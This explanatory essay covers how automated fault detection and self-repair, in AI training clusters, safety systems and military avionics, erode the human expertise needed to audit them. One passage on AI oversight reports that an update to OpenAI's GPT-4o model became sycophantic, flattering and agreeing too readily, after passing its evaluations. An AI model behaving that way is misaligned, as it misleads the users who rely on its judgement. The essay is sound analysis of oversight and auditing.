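# Losing the human expertise needed to audit self-diagnosing, self-maintaining AI systems

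## What is a self-maintaining system, and what does its auditor need to know?

A self-maintaining system is a machine or program that detects, locates and corrects at least some of its own faults without a person. During the twentieth century engineers gave this ability, in varying degrees, to military aircraft, telephone exchanges and industrial plants, and they now give it to the data centres that train artificial intelligence (AI). It makes maintenance faster and cheaper, but it may also cause deskilling, which is the loss of skill in a person or workforce because a machine now does the work that built it. How much that loss matters depends on who still needs the skill, and auditors may be among them. An audit is an examination by someone independent of the system and its makers, ending in a judgement that others rely on. An auditor who cannot tell a healthy machine from a faulty one can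 rely only on the machine's own status report.

### One kind of fault, handled twice

Training a large AI model takes hundreds or thousands of computers working in step, so a single slow one slows the rest. *Minder* (Deng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes a case at the Chinese technology company ByteDance, in a training job running on 128 machines. One machine's PCIe link, which connects components such as its processors and network card, slowed from 6.4 to 4 gigabits per second. Data backed up in the network card, which sent out a surge of pause signals. Throughput then fell across all the machines, from 6.5 to 4.9 gigabits per second, and the chips doing the training received too little data.

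The job had slowed but not stopped, and at that time engineers got an alert only when a job stopped. Once the search began, the engineer in charge checked the model's settings and software versions, the network team checked traffic, packet loss, drivers and routing, and the storage and hardware teams checked disks, processors and scheduling. The count of pause signals would have shown which machine was at fault, but nobody looked at it promptly. The search took 40 minutes. Such work was routine. *OPT* (2022), Meta's report on training a large language model, records at least 35 manual restarts in two months, in which staff paused the run, tested for bad machines, set them aside and resumed from a saved copy.

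Minder is also the name of the program that Deng and colleagues built to take over the search. It relies on the machines in a training job doing nearly the same work at the same moment. Every eight minutes or so, it fetches the last 15 minutes of readings from each machine, such as processor use, network traffic and pause signals. It takes one type of reading at a time, starting with the most informative, removes noise with a small neural network, and measures how far each machine's readings are from the others'. If the same machine stands out for four minutes, Minder alerts the engineers and a control program. The cluster software then blocks that machine, replaces it and restarts the job from a recent saved copy.

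Deng and colleagues report a reaction time of 3.6 seconds, but that covers only fetching and processing data. With the four-minute wait and the gap between checks, a fault would go unreported for roughly four to twelve minutes, which is still far better than 40 minutes. In tests on real past faults, Minder caught 88% of them, and about 90% of its alarms were correct. It did worse on slow PCIe links, because when several links in one machine fail together, the trouble spreads too fast for once-a-second readings to show where it began.

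Because the system removes suspect machines so quickly, Deng and colleagues found it hard to check whether all of them had been faulty. They therefore kept only the cases in the test that engineers could confirm by hand, from logs or hardware tests, so the program's accuracy figure depends on the same manual skill that the program replaces.

The cause of a fault often stays unknown as well. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's broader system, ByteRobust, which by design prioritizes isolating faults quickly over diagnosing them precisely. When quick checks can't identify the faulty machine, ByteRobust removes a whole group of machines that probably contains it. This makes economic sense because leaving thousands of chips idle costs more than removing a few healthy machines unnecessarily. But unless someone examines the removed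 machines later, nobody learns what caused the fault.

### From built-in test to self-maintenance

Automated maintenance combines several older techniques. One is the built-in test, which uses circuits or software inside a machine to check whether it is working and report faults. *Built-in Test*, a reference entry from the engineering association IEEE, traces the idea to military aviation in the 1960s and 1970s, when crews needed to check aircraft on the flight line without special ground equipment. Some of these tests run at power-up, some when a technician starts them, and some continuously in the background. Minder does roughly the last of these for a cluster of computers. Designers must trade diagnostic coverage, the share of possible faults that a test detects, against false alarms.

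In self-calibration, an instrument corrects its own readings, for example at every power-up or once a shift. Beamex's *Self-calibration*, a dictionary entry from an instrument maker, says this is not equivalent to periodic calibration, in which someone checks the instrument's performance against a standard. Self-calibration is strictly a form of adjustment, and an instrument usually needs a new calibration after any adjustment, according to JCGM's *adjustment of a measuring system*, an entry in the international vocabulary of measurement. If a kitchen scale zeroes itself with a spoon on the pan, for instance, every reading after the spoon is removed will be too low by the spoon's weight.

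Self-repair means that a system restores its own function, usually by restarting something, switching to a spare or going back to an earlier version. Most often, this works around the broken part and leaves its repair for later. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a training campaign on about 10,500 chips in which the system resolved 89 of 99 recorded failures automatically. Of the other ten, two needed people to step in after automatic recovery failed, seven had their recovery interrupted, and for the last it is unclear from the records whether a person or the software restored service. Repair software tries a reboot or a power cycle, and some faults go to the vendor. A machine that returns from repair must pass a stress test of two to two and a half hours. The system still needs human maintainers, though few for its size. Two people stay on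 call throughout and record each failure and its remedy in a shared logbook.

### Operator, maintainer, designer, auditor

The operator uses the system for its intended purpose, as the engineer in charge of the training job did at ByteDance. The maintainer finds and fixes faults, as the network, storage and hardware teams did. The designer decides what the system does and which faults its tests check for, as Deng and colleagues did when they chose the readings and the four-minute threshold. This example has no auditor. An auditor would have come from outside, checked how many of the machines that Minder removed were really faulty and how many faulty ones it left running, and given an answer that others, such as a customer paying for the chips, could rely on.

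One person can hold several of these roles in a small workshop, though an auditor cannot audit their own work. Automation mainly shrinks the maintainer's role. The operator still has a job to run, and the designer has more to do than before. But maintainers handle faults every day, so shrinking their role may remove both a way to train auditors and a pool of people to recruit them from. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised a related worry about operators, that automation leaves them the rare, hard cases and removes the routine practice that would prepare them.

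### Knowledge that is hard to write down

The departure of maintainers matters more because much of what they know is tacit knowledge, which they show in practice but have not written down or cannot fully put into words. The idea comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". The philosophical article *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* quotes his example of a familiar face, which people can pick out among a million others, usually without being able to say how.

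In the 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. Written sources alone were not enough for any scientist there, and everyone who succeeded had got something crucial from personal contact. His *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* sorts such knowledge into three kinds.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could state but don't, because they keep it secret or don't realize that someone else needs it. A network engineer may know that a burst of pause signals from one machine suggests a slow link, but never mention it to the person running the training job because it seems too obvious. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. A technician uses it to feel that a connector has not seated properly, or to hear that the bearing in a cooling fan is about to fail.

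Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and people acquire it by taking part in the group's life. In Collins's example of the master baker, machines can take over much of the baker's work, but not the judgement of how imperfect a loaf can be and still be acceptable. A maintenance crew makes a similar judgement when it decides that a slightly slow machine is good enough for one job but not another.

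Collins thinks that people could in principle make the relational and somatic kinds of tacit knowledge explicit. Polanyi's formula for staying upright on a bicycle, for example, is to steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance. No human rides that way, but a robot with fast enough reactions might. But Collins holds that nobody can make collective knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", though he allows that a future science of social life might change that. Since the three kinds usually occur together, a departing crew's manual will capture only some of what the crew knew.

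*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that Collins confuses a task with a person's knowledge of the task. A robot could cycle by following the formula, but that is a fact about cycling and has no bearing on what the cyclist knows. The article makes a similar point about the lasers. Some builders copied a short electrical lead from earlier designs without knowing that its length mattered, so it is doubtful that they had even tacit knowledge of this.

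The objection is a good one, and Minder illustrates it. Engineers find a slow link by tracing pause signals to a full buffer, and the full buffer to the link. Minder only compares machines and uses none of that reasoning. Automating the search this way produces the same result without the understanding, and a company that looked only at results might not notice the loss for years.

### What an auditor has to be able to do

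An auditor first has to know what normal behavior is, which varies with the job. Deng and colleagues mention a graphics chip running at 70 degrees Celsius, which is abnormal at a clock speed of 1,350 megahertz but normal at 1,800. Minder avoids this problem by looking for a machine that behaves differently from the others. This works as long as most of the machines are healthy, which an auditor cannot assume.

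Auditors also have some reason to doubt a clean report. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of how permanent faults in graphics chips affect training, found that in many cases the training loss looked normal while faulty hardware was corrupting the computation. The loss is the error score that engineers watch to see whether a model is learning. Wan and colleagues report that ByteDance's engineers encountered this kind of silent corruption and needed more than eight hours of offline stress testing to find the machines responsible. Ordinary diagnostics often cannot reproduce such errors quickly.

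That search succeeded because people ran a test outside the system's routine. Engineers call a periodic outside check a proof test, and it is meant to find faults that the self-test misses. Another approach is to plant a fault and check whether the system raises an alarm. Deng and colleagues did this with Minder by slowing links in two of four machines, and the program found both. But that trial used millisecond-level readings, while daily service uses once-a-second readings. An auditor would want to repeat the trial with once-a-second readings and a fault that the designers had not picked.

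Of the skills an auditor needs, the ability to recognise a fault that nobody has listed is the hardest to specify. In May 2025, OpenAI explained why its reviewers had passed an update to its GPT-4o model that turned out to be sycophantic (too ready to flatter and agree). The offline evaluations "generally looked good", a small trial with users seemed to go well, and no deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers had nevertheless remarked that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. A single case cannot show how often such hunches are right, and halting a launch for every one would block most launches, but a review based only on the listed tests would have found no sign of the problem.

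### From machines to AI oversight

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers adjusted during training on data, and only in small part from rules that a programmer wrote. An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to pursue a task over many steps. AI oversight means watching AI systems and stepping in when they create a risk. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of how a system behaves across many tasks, often over days or weeks, and compliance oversight, which enforces laws and contracts. Operators do much of the real-time oversight, and designers do much of the systemic oversight. Auditing is closest to compliance oversight, but an auditor may have no power to change anything and instead provides a judgement that others act on.

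Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person can oversee a system effectively only if they have the power to affect what happens, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. An auditor can get the power from a regulator or a customer, but the knowledge is harder to get from someone else. Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge to achieve the purpose, not perfect knowledge. It is far from settled how much is enough for an AI system.

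AI systems increasingly test, monitor and repair themselves, and people may lose the practical knowledge needed to audit them. This is cause for alarm only if the skill is disappearing, auditors need it, and no one can keep it alive. The history of aircraft, telephone and plant technicians bears on whether the skill is disappearing. Auditors may not need it, because interactional expertise, the ability to discuss and judge a field's work competently, may be enough without contributory expertise, the ability to do that work. If they do need it, keeping it alive depends on whether some institution can give people regular practice at work that machines now do faster, and on who would pay for it.

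## What can a self-test miss?

An auditor has to find the faults that a self-test misses. Engineers measure a self-test by its diagnostic coverage, which is the share of faults it detects, weighted by how often each fault occurs. In safety work they usually count only dangerous faults, those that would stop a protective device from acting in an emergency. If a device develops ten dangerous faults per million hours and its self-test detects nine of them, its coverage is 90%.

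Self-test coverage differs widely from part to part. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a set of training slides on the international safety standard IEC 61508, works through a system that closes valves when pressure gets too high. The failure rates in the example imply coverage of 99.6% for the processor, about 62% for the pressure sensors and only 16% for the valves. Electronics can check themselves constantly, but a valve that has stood open for a year may be stuck, and the only way to be sure is to move it. The valves account for about four fifths of the system's chance of failing.

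### Faults that get past the test

Engineers estimate coverage from a list of the ways a part can fail, so the estimate leaves out any fault nobody thought of. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth twice pitched nose-down without any command from its pilots. At least 119 people were hurt, 12 of them seriously, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011). One of the three units that measure airspeed, altitude and the angle of the wing to the airflow had begun sending wrong values marked as valid. The unit's processor was probably labelling one measurement as another, so an altitude could be sent as an angle.

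The manufacturer had estimated that the unit's self-test would detect 93.5% of all its failures, and 98.5% of those in the processor module, where ATSB traced this fault. One test sent a dummy pattern of ones and zeros through the unit's transmitters and read it back. This was a good check of the transmitters, but it could not show whether the processor had given them the right number to send. ATSB found no sign that any of the tests had malfunctioned. No one had anticipated the fault. It occurred only three times in 128 million hours of operation, too rarely to have much effect on the share of failures detected, so the 98.5% estimate may well have been accurate.

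The same fault disabled part of the monitoring. One check compared the wing angle with the aircraft's pitch, but it relied on pitch data that the unit had by then marked as invalid. The unit also failed to log its own faults properly. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables both a part and its backup or monitor. The cause may be a shared power supply, shared memory or one design team's mistaken assumption. Identical software can spread a fault across a whole network, as in the 1990 collapse of AT&T's long-distance telephone service.

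A backup is much less useful when a single cause can disable both it and the original. In the shutdown system, the 61508 Association assumes that 10% of one valve's dangerous faults would affect the other valve at the same time. Under the standard's formulas, a single valve tested once a year would fail about 95 times in 10,000 emergencies. Two independent valves would both fail about once in 10,000, but shared faults raise that to about ten. The same limit applies to a monitor that shares hardware or assumptions with the machine it monitors.

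Other faults are intermittent. A corroded connector or a cracked solder joint may break contact only when the equipment shakes or gets cold, then work normally on a technician's bench. Engineers call a reported fault that nobody can reproduce a no-fault-found event. Ungar stresses in *Causes and Costs of No Fault Found Events* that such a report may come from a real but intermittent fault or from a false alarm. Poor calibration or badly chosen tolerances can also make the tester reject good units or pass bad ones.

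It is often hard to tell which explanation is right. Kinseng and colleagues studied car cruise-control modules that had been returned to the manufacturer after customer complaints, and 96% of them passed the bench test. They concluded that the test was inappropriate because it did not reproduce conditions in a car. Ungar, who discusses the study, suspects that many of the modules had never been faulty. The 96% figure is consistent with both explanations, and settling the question would have required testing the modules in cars.

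### How long a fault stays hidden

A fault that the self-test cannot see stays in place until a proof test finds it or an emergency exposes it. IEC 61508 turns this into an estimate of how likely a protective device is to fail when an emergency comes. For a device with a single channel, meaning no backup, and ignoring repair time, the formula is roughly:

average probability of failure on demand ≈ (1 − coverage) × dangerous failure rate × proof-test interval ÷ 2

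The first two terms give the rate at which hidden faults appear. The formula divides by two because a fault can appear at any time between two tests, so it stays hidden for half the interval on average. Lundteigen and Rausand point out in *Calculation of PFD using RBD* that the result is also the average share of time the device is out of action.

Suppose a device has a dangerous failure rate of 0.00001 per hour, or about one failure every 11 years, and its self-test has 90% coverage. With a proof test every year, or 8,760 hours, the average probability that the device has failed undetected is about 0.0044, so it would be out of action for about 38 hours in an average year without anyone knowing. With a proof test every ten years, the probability is about 0.044, or 16 days a year. The longer interval moves the device from the second-lowest of the standard's four safety levels to the lowest.

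Raising coverage to 99% cuts both figures tenfold, to 0.00044 and 0.0044. But the better self-test with a proof test every ten years is only as safe as the poorer one with a proof test every year, so a company that runs proof tests less often because coverage has improved can lose everything it gained. Higher coverage also reduces only the number of hidden faults, not how long each one stays hidden, which still averages six months with yearly proof tests and five years with one every decade.

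Testing the same things more often also helps only up to a point. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses made-up figures for a valve that a plant can test fully only during a shutdown every four years. With full tests alone, the valve's probability of failure is 0.032. If staff also move the valve part of the way every three months, the probability falls to 0.015. Moving it every hour would lower the probability only to 0.014, because some faults don't show up in a partial test. Most of those faults are in a category HSE calls "other unknown failures".

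Proof tests miss faults too. In one example from the 61508 Association, staff time a valve's movement and inspect it, but don't check whether it leaks when closed. That test finds 85% of the faults that matter. With similarly imperfect tests for the other parts, the shutdown system cuts the risk by a factor of 295, compared with 717 if the tests were perfect. So whoever writes the proof test has to know how valves fail in practice, and people who have repaired them are the most likely to know.

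### Why most alarms can be false

A self-test can also report faults that don't exist. Suppose it catches 95% of faulty units and wrongly flags 2% of healthy ones. The table shows the results for a fleet of 1,000 units, depending on how many are really faulty.

| | 1% of units faulty | 0.1% of units faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty units | 10 | 1 |
| Faulty units flagged | 9.5 | 0.95 |
| Healthy units flagged | 19.8 | 20.0 |
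| Share of alarms that are false | 68% | 95% |

The test is equally good in both columns. The share of alarms that are false rises because there are fewer real faults to find, while the number of healthy units stays almost the same. The 2% rate is also optimistic. Ungar calls it a typical specification that many systems struggle to meet, and gives an example with a 10% rate where 3% of units are faulty and 77% of alarms are false. Tightening a test's limits to catch more faults tends to make this worse, because it also flags more healthy units.

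Technicians with better equipment therefore see fewer real faults to learn from and have more reason to distrust alarms. Following up 100 alarms would turn up about 32 real faults in the first fleet but only four or five in the second. A technician who dismissed every alarm in the second fleet would be right 95% of the time but would miss every fault the test had detected.

A second test can help a lot if its errors are independent of the first test's. If staff used such a test, equally accurate, on every flagged unit in the second fleet, the share of alarms that are false would fall from 95% to about 31%. But rerunning the same test may repeat the error, or miss an intermittent fault that it caught the first time. An independent test usually needs different equipment, or a person who knows another way to check.

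### Repairs that remove the evidence

The faulty unit on the Qantas aircraft worked normally after someone switched it off and on again. It had failed in the same way in September 2006, then ran for two years without any reported problem. After the 2008 accident, the ATSB and the manufacturers tried many possible triggers but could not reproduce the fault. Automatic repair systems also commonly use restarts, which can erase the only state in which anyone could have studied the fault.

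The investigators got most of their information from records outside the faulty unit, including the flight recorder and the logs of the two healthy units. These records let them trace the fault to the processor module and rule out most explanations, but not determine what had triggered it. The manufacturer also had no record of which batches of chips had gone into each unit, so the ATSB could not work out how many others shared the weakness. Investigators can use logs to reconstruct the order and timing of events, but not to recover a measurement that nobody took or data that a restart has cleared from memory.

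Sometimes a system keeps evidence of a fault but nobody uses it. Johnson and Holloway describe one such case in *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software*. In June 2001 an accelerometer failed in a Boeing 777. The unit containing it had spares, so the software ignored the failed sensor and the aircraft kept flying. The failure produced a maintenance message that technicians could read on a ground terminal, but no warning for the pilots, and the operator could decide on economic grounds when to replace the unit. Because of a software error, the unit stopped treating the sensor as faulty after a restart, and it did not check the stored message when it started up.

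In August 2005, as the aircraft climbed out of Perth, a second accelerometer failed and the unit resumed using one that had been broken since 2001. The aircraft pitched up, and its indicated airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots before the crew regained control. ATSB's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, Western Australia* (2007) records no injuries. The fault message from 2001 was accurate, but it did not lead anyone to replace the unit. An auditor who checked only that the system kept logs would have found nothing wrong.

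Maintenance records can also have gaps. Simpson, Bailey and colleagues (1986), in *Prediction and Analysis of Testability Attributes*, wanted to measure how well self-tests worked on US Air Force equipment. The records did not fully show what had prompted each repair, such as a self-test or a pilot's complaint, or how the technician had located the fault, so nobody could calculate coverage from them. Simpson and colleagues also left out faults that no one ever detects, because they could not count them. That was reasonable for managing repairs, but an auditor has to worry about those faults.

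### The case for fewer human checks

Human checks carry risks too. During the Second World War, the biologist C. H. Waddington and his team studied British patrol bombers and found that unplanned repairs rose sharply after each 50-hour service, then fell steadily until the next one. According to AOPA, an American pilots' association, the team recommended less frequent servicing. In 1978 Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap of United Airlines reported that 89% of the aircraft part types they had analysed showed no age at which they began to wear out. Replacing such parts on a schedule brings no benefit. AIN (2026), an aviation news outlet, quotes their warning that an overhaul often raises the failure rate, because new or newly rebuilt equipment fails more often at first.

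Recent accident data are also good evidence that maintenance introduces faults. Scarpazza and Hutter's *Quantifying the Risk of Accidents and Serious Incidents Due to Maintenance* (2025) compared light aircraft accidents in the United States caused by the aircraft alone with those caused by human error alone. Accidents caused by human error should depend much less on how recently a mechanic had inspected the aircraft. The risk was 33.8% above the baseline in the first hour after an inspection and stayed higher for at least 31 hours. The study did not count the accidents that inspections prevented, so it does not show that inspections do more harm than good.

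In *Risk Effectiveness Evaluation of Surveillance Testing*, Kim, Martorell and colleagues compared the risk that tests at nuclear power plants prevent with the risk they cause. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, recorded 17,540 routine tests under one operating licence in 1987, more than 40 a day. For the valves that shut off a reactor's main steam lines, about one test in 15 disturbed the plant enough to lead to, or require, a reactor shutdown. Testing these valves every three months still prevented nearly three times as much risk of core damage as it caused, but testing them more often than every 50 days would have caused more risk than it prevented. One plant was testing them every two weeks. For emergency diesel generators, the researchers estimated that wear would make monthly tests no longer worthwhile about five years after an overhaul, and quarterly tests after about 28 years, though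 they had to pool data from several studies.

To include this kind of harm in the failure formula, suppose that each proof test puts the device from the earlier example out of action for eight hours. Total downtime is then lowest with tests about five and a half months apart at 90% coverage and about 17 months apart at 99%. A tenfold cut in hidden faults therefore justifies testing about a third as often, but some testing is still worthwhile at any coverage below 100%.

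All of this assumes the coverage figure is right, and the best way to check it is to look at what human inspections still find. AIN reports that the aircraft maker Textron Aviation did something similar when it used fleet data and some design changes to lengthen one business jet's inspection interval from 12 to 18 months. NRC also reviewed its rules on testing reactors while they are running. Its staff agreed in *Line-Item Technical Specifications Improvements to Reduce Surveillance Requirements* (1993) that less testing could improve safety and reduce wear, but they found that most of the tests were important and that only a small fraction of the intervals should be longer.

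## What happened to avionics technicians when aircraft began to test themselves?

Avionics, the electronics of an aircraft, was among the first fields in which machines took over part of their own diagnosis. The US Air Force tried to close the workshops where many skilled avionics technicians worked. Some of those workshops are still open, and self-test was only one of several reasons for closing the others.

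### Flight line, shop and depot

US forces have traditionally repaired aircraft at three levels. On the flight line, technicians work out which box of electronics has failed and swap it for a good one. They send the bad box to an intermediate shop, usually on the same base, where other technicians find the faulty circuit board and replace it. Boxes that the shop can't fix go to a depot, a large central repair facility. Adams (2013), in *Military Maintenance*, notes that depot staff can also repair the boards and replace single chips.

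By the early 1980s the shops already relied on automation. F-16 technicians connected a box to a test station, which compared its performance with preset limits and printed a list of faults. Such a list often isn't enough to find the underlying fault. Jolodosky and Zolotov (2018), in *Demonstration of Sensor Data Integration Across Naval Aviation Maintenance*, explain that the Navy's test bench may stop at the first failure in a fixed sequence, and that this failure may be a symptom of another fault. The technician fixes the part, runs the tests again and may find another failure. More than 10% of the time, the bench finds nothing wrong.

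A technician who works on many radar receivers a year can learn which failures are symptoms of other faults, which board to suspect and when to doubt the test bench. Someone who only swaps boxes has less chance to learn this, because other people diagnose the faults in another building.

Adams gives an example of this kind of skill from a Coast Guard helicopter shop, whose staff work from wiring diagrams, a handheld meter and years of experience. They once traced a problem to two diodes, one on each engine, that were corroded and installed backwards. A self-test that only compared the two engines might have missed this, since both had the same defect.

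### Faults that nobody could find

The Air Force's F-16 contracts required the avionics to detect 95% of failures and to locate 95% on the flight line. In practice, technicians often found no fault. Sometimes they could not reproduce a reported fault on the aircraft, which the Air Force calls a cannot-duplicate event. Other times they removed a box that then passed its tests in the shop, which is a retest-OK event. These no-fault-found events use up technicians' time and keep good equipment out of service.

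Gemas (1983), in *Aircraft Avionic System Maintenance Cannot Duplicate and Retest-Ok Analytical Source Analysis*, looked for the causes of unconfirmed faults in a year of records from three F-16 wings, based at Hill, MacDill and Nellis. Technicians had closed 54% of the reports on the fire control system, which helps the pilot aim weapons, without finding a fault, compared with 12% for one unit of the radar. The 54% is probably inflated, because staff could log an unexplained fault against the whole system but a solved one against the part responsible. Gemas recommended more detailed codes so that staff would log fewer faults against the whole system.

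Cannot-duplicate rates did not differ significantly between the wings, so there was no evidence in the records that any one flight line was worse at finding faults. Retest-OK rates for the radar unit did differ between wings and between individual test stations. Whether a box passed may therefore have depended partly on which station tested it or who was running the station, but the two effects could not be separated using the records. All three wings told Gemas that their stations were in good condition, but their staff had changed a lot. Hill was supplying experienced people to new F-16 units, and the share of its technicians at the higher skill levels fell from 75% to 25%. Nellis had too many trainees.

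Gemas also checked whether some aircraft had more of these events than others. If the events had occurred at random, about 46 aircraft would have had none, but 120 did. Gemas attributed the differences between aircraft to chance, which is hard to reconcile with that result. The calculation assumed that all the aircraft used their radar equally, so the differences might have arisen because some flew more than others. Intermittent faults that kept recurring in the same aircraft might also explain them.

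The evidence is weak for the study's best-known finding, that half of these closures were wrong. Gemas examined 129 cases in which technicians had closed a report on the radar unit without finding a fault and had later repaired the unit. In half of them, the repair came on the same day or the next. This shows that many closures were premature, but the share that were wrong can't be calculated from a sample that excludes closures with no later repair. Gemas concluded that the self-tests and test stations were ineffective, either because they were poorly designed or because technicians had too little help in interpreting the results. MacDill responded by having a senior technician sign off on every no-fault closure.

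### Why the Air Force wanted the shops gone

Later in the 1980s, the Air Force began to see the shops as a military weakness. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *More Sorties—Less Support* (1987) presents the case for a reliability program meant to free aircraft from their support equipment. The avionics shops, which had no protection against bombing, had been among the weak points in Salty Demo, an exercise that simulated an attack on an air base. The shops were also hard to move. Their test stations needed a forklift, and Flint and Fox's *An Investigation into the Impacts of Alternative Maintenance Concepts* cites a study in which the support equipment for one F-15 squadron filled three C-141 transport aircraft.

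For the new F-15E, the Air Force adopted a stopgap, a test set that two people could carry. It aimed higher with the Advanced Tactical Fighter, which became the F-22. It wanted a squadron to need fewer than half as many maintainers as existing fighter squadrons and only eight C-141 transports to carry its support, and then to be able to fight for 30 days without resupply.

Flint and Fox, writing for the Air Force in April 1990, added cost and staffing as reasons. Congress was cutting personnel, and the shops needed highly skilled people who were hard to recruit and keep. More reliable equipment also left many maintainers with little to do, and some were busy only 10–35% of the time. Flint and Fox called this the "Maytag repairman" syndrome, after the idle repairman in a washing machine advertisement.

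They also warned that technicians lose skill as equipment becomes more reliable, because they get less practice at troubleshooting. Failures would be rarer but might be harder to diagnose. Flint and Fox expected portable computers to fill the gap with instructions and diagnostic advice. That would help with faults that someone had already understood and written up, but much less with new ones.

### How many jobs went

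The Air Force began testing repair without intermediate shops in July 1991. *Evaluations of alternative maintenance structures* (Abell and Shulman, 1992) reports that in the first trial, the F-16 wing at Hill moved its test stations out of its own maintenance operation. The Air Force began applying the idea across the service in fiscal year 1994, under the name Two Level Maintenance, and expected to cut 5,888 posts by 1999.

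GAO's *Air Force Maintenance* (1996), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, records a much smaller change. By September 1995 the Air Force had cut 1,852 authorized posts. Officials told GAO that the people in those posts had not necessarily left, or even stopped doing the same work in the same place. The officials could not say how many jobs had actually been eliminated.

Repair work had not moved to depots as planned either. The Air Force had planned to include 2,023 types of avionics equipment but cut the list to 1,171. It had expected bases to send 80% of these items to depots for repair, but they sent 47%, and GAO concluded that the bases were still repairing the other 53% themselves. Air Force officials disagreed, and suggested that better diagnosis on base was screening out items that needed no depot repair. If they were right, the 53% would partly reflect the success of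 self-test, but GAO's figures don't show which explanation is correct.

Closing a shop also meant relying on spare parts instead of repair skills. A deployed squadron with a shop can carry circuit boards and repair its boxes, but one without a shop must carry whole spare boxes, which cost more. GAO found that the spares kits for five types of aircraft would rise in value from $1.28 billion to $1.82 billion. Most of the increase was for the B-52, which had not had such kits before and needed them anyway for a new mission, so the Air Force did not count that part as a cost of the program.

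Depots would also have to handle a sudden rise in work during a war. One depot had so little avionics work in peacetime that it moved about 40 people to other repair jobs. An official there warned that a conflict could double or triple the load and overwhelm the depots. The San Antonio depot, which the Air Force had renovated to take on shop work, was closing by 1999, according to GAO's *Air Force Depot Maintenance*.

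Some of the shops never closed. Aviation Today (2022) describes a 68-person shop at Seymour Johnson Air Force Base in North Carolina that maintained the avionics of 94 F-15Es, including their radars. In May 2026 BAE Systems (2026) announced an upgrade to the test stations used in F-16 intermediate shops. So the Air Force kept some of these technicians, but nobody recorded how many it cut.

### Self-diagnosis on the F-35

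The F-35 fighter relies much more on software for its maintenance. According to DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, each squadron has servers running a logistics system called ALIS, which processes data from the aircraft to identify faults, track the remaining life of parts and manage supplies.

DOT&E found in its fiscal year 2017 report that most ALIS functions worked as intended only with a lot of manual effort. One application used fault codes to list aircraft as unfit for their missions while another listed the same aircraft as fit. Testers first noted this conflict in 2012. The F-35 program also planned a software filter to reduce false alarms from the aircraft's self-diagnosis. Such a filter can also hide real faults, so someone has to check what it removes.

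In June 2017 a Marine squadron at Yuma, Arizona, stopped flying after it discovered that ALIS was not properly tracking the use of engine parts. Such an error can leave a worn part in service with a clean record.

DOT&E also urged the program to set up intermediate-level repair "as soon as possible", so that aircraft would spend less time waiting for spare parts, especially when deployed or at sea. Thirty years earlier, the Air Force had called its own, similar repair shops a weakness.

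### Where the knowledge went

Some of the shops' work moved to depots, whose staff can know the electronics more deeply. Adams reports that technicians at the Oklahoma City depot worked out how to repair a group of circuit cards that the Air Force used to throw away. The same depot took over the repair of eight types of B-1 bomber equipment directly from the flight line and cleared their urgent backorders. Centralizing the work seems to have improved service for these parts. But a depot technician sees only the box, not the aircraft, and may never learn what the pilot noticed or how the wiring around the box behaved.

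Other work went to manufacturers. Adams describes contracts under which the Air Force buys hours of use of a targeting pod at a fixed price and the vendor handles the repairs. Rockwell Collins, which supported the head-up displays on some 880 Navy fighters, told Adams that it had raised their readiness from below 85% to 99%. The company was describing its own work, but vendors do have good reasons to be skilled at maintenance, since they designed the equipment and see failures from the whole fleet.

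But the customer then depends on the vendor to find out what is wrong. In its report for fiscal year 2016, DOT&E found that F-35 units had to rely on contractor support and workarounds that would be hard to use in combat. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, kept the fleet's failure records in its own database. A joint team chaired by government staff reviewed those records for accuracy, but the database did not meet new security rules, so government staff could not open it from their own networks. The team's members still had the expertise to review the records, but without the data they held only a few ad hoc reviews for nearly a year.

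Such problems are behind the dispute over a military "right to repair", which would let the armed forces get the manuals, data, parts and tools they need to fix equipment they have bought. Supporters point to the cost and delay of waiting for contractors, while contractors want to protect their intellectual property. In 2025 both houses of Congress put versions of the right into their drafts of the annual defence bill, but Congress left them out of the final bill.

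### Giving the machine's data to technicians

Even data a service already holds may not reach the people who could use it. The Navy's Super Hornet fighter records self-test codes in flight, and squadron technicians use them to choose which box to remove. But the intermediate repair shop at Oceana, Virginia, received the box without the codes. In 2017 Jolodosky and Zolotov, of the research organization CNA, ran a trial in which squadrons sent the codes along with faulty radar parts.

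Shop technicians entered the codes into a spreadsheet that suggested likely causes, then weighed those causes against their test bench results. They trusted some codes outright, such as one that always meant a fault in the transmitter's low-voltage circuits. They checked others on an aircraft first, and ignored some. A few times, they noticed that a radar receiver had arrived with a transmitter's codes.

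The table compares the 39 repairs in which technicians clearly had the right codes with 213 repairs from earlier that year. The last column covers the other 31 repairs in the trial, and its figures are calculated from the averages that Jolodosky and Zolotov give for all 70.

| Average per repair | Before the trial | With the codes | Other repairs in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days to complete | 18.4 | 10.2 | about 15 |
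| Parts ordered | 5.4 | 3.1 | about 6 |
| Hours of labour | 54 | 43 | about 90 |

With the codes, repairs took 45% less time, and Jolodosky and Zolotov estimated a 4% probability of getting an average that low by chance. But the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. The other 31 repairs were also quicker than before, so something else may have sped up the shop. They also needed about twice as much labour as the 39 repairs with codes, which suggests that the 39 included more of the easy jobs. A fair test would have sent the codes with a randomly chosen half of the parts.

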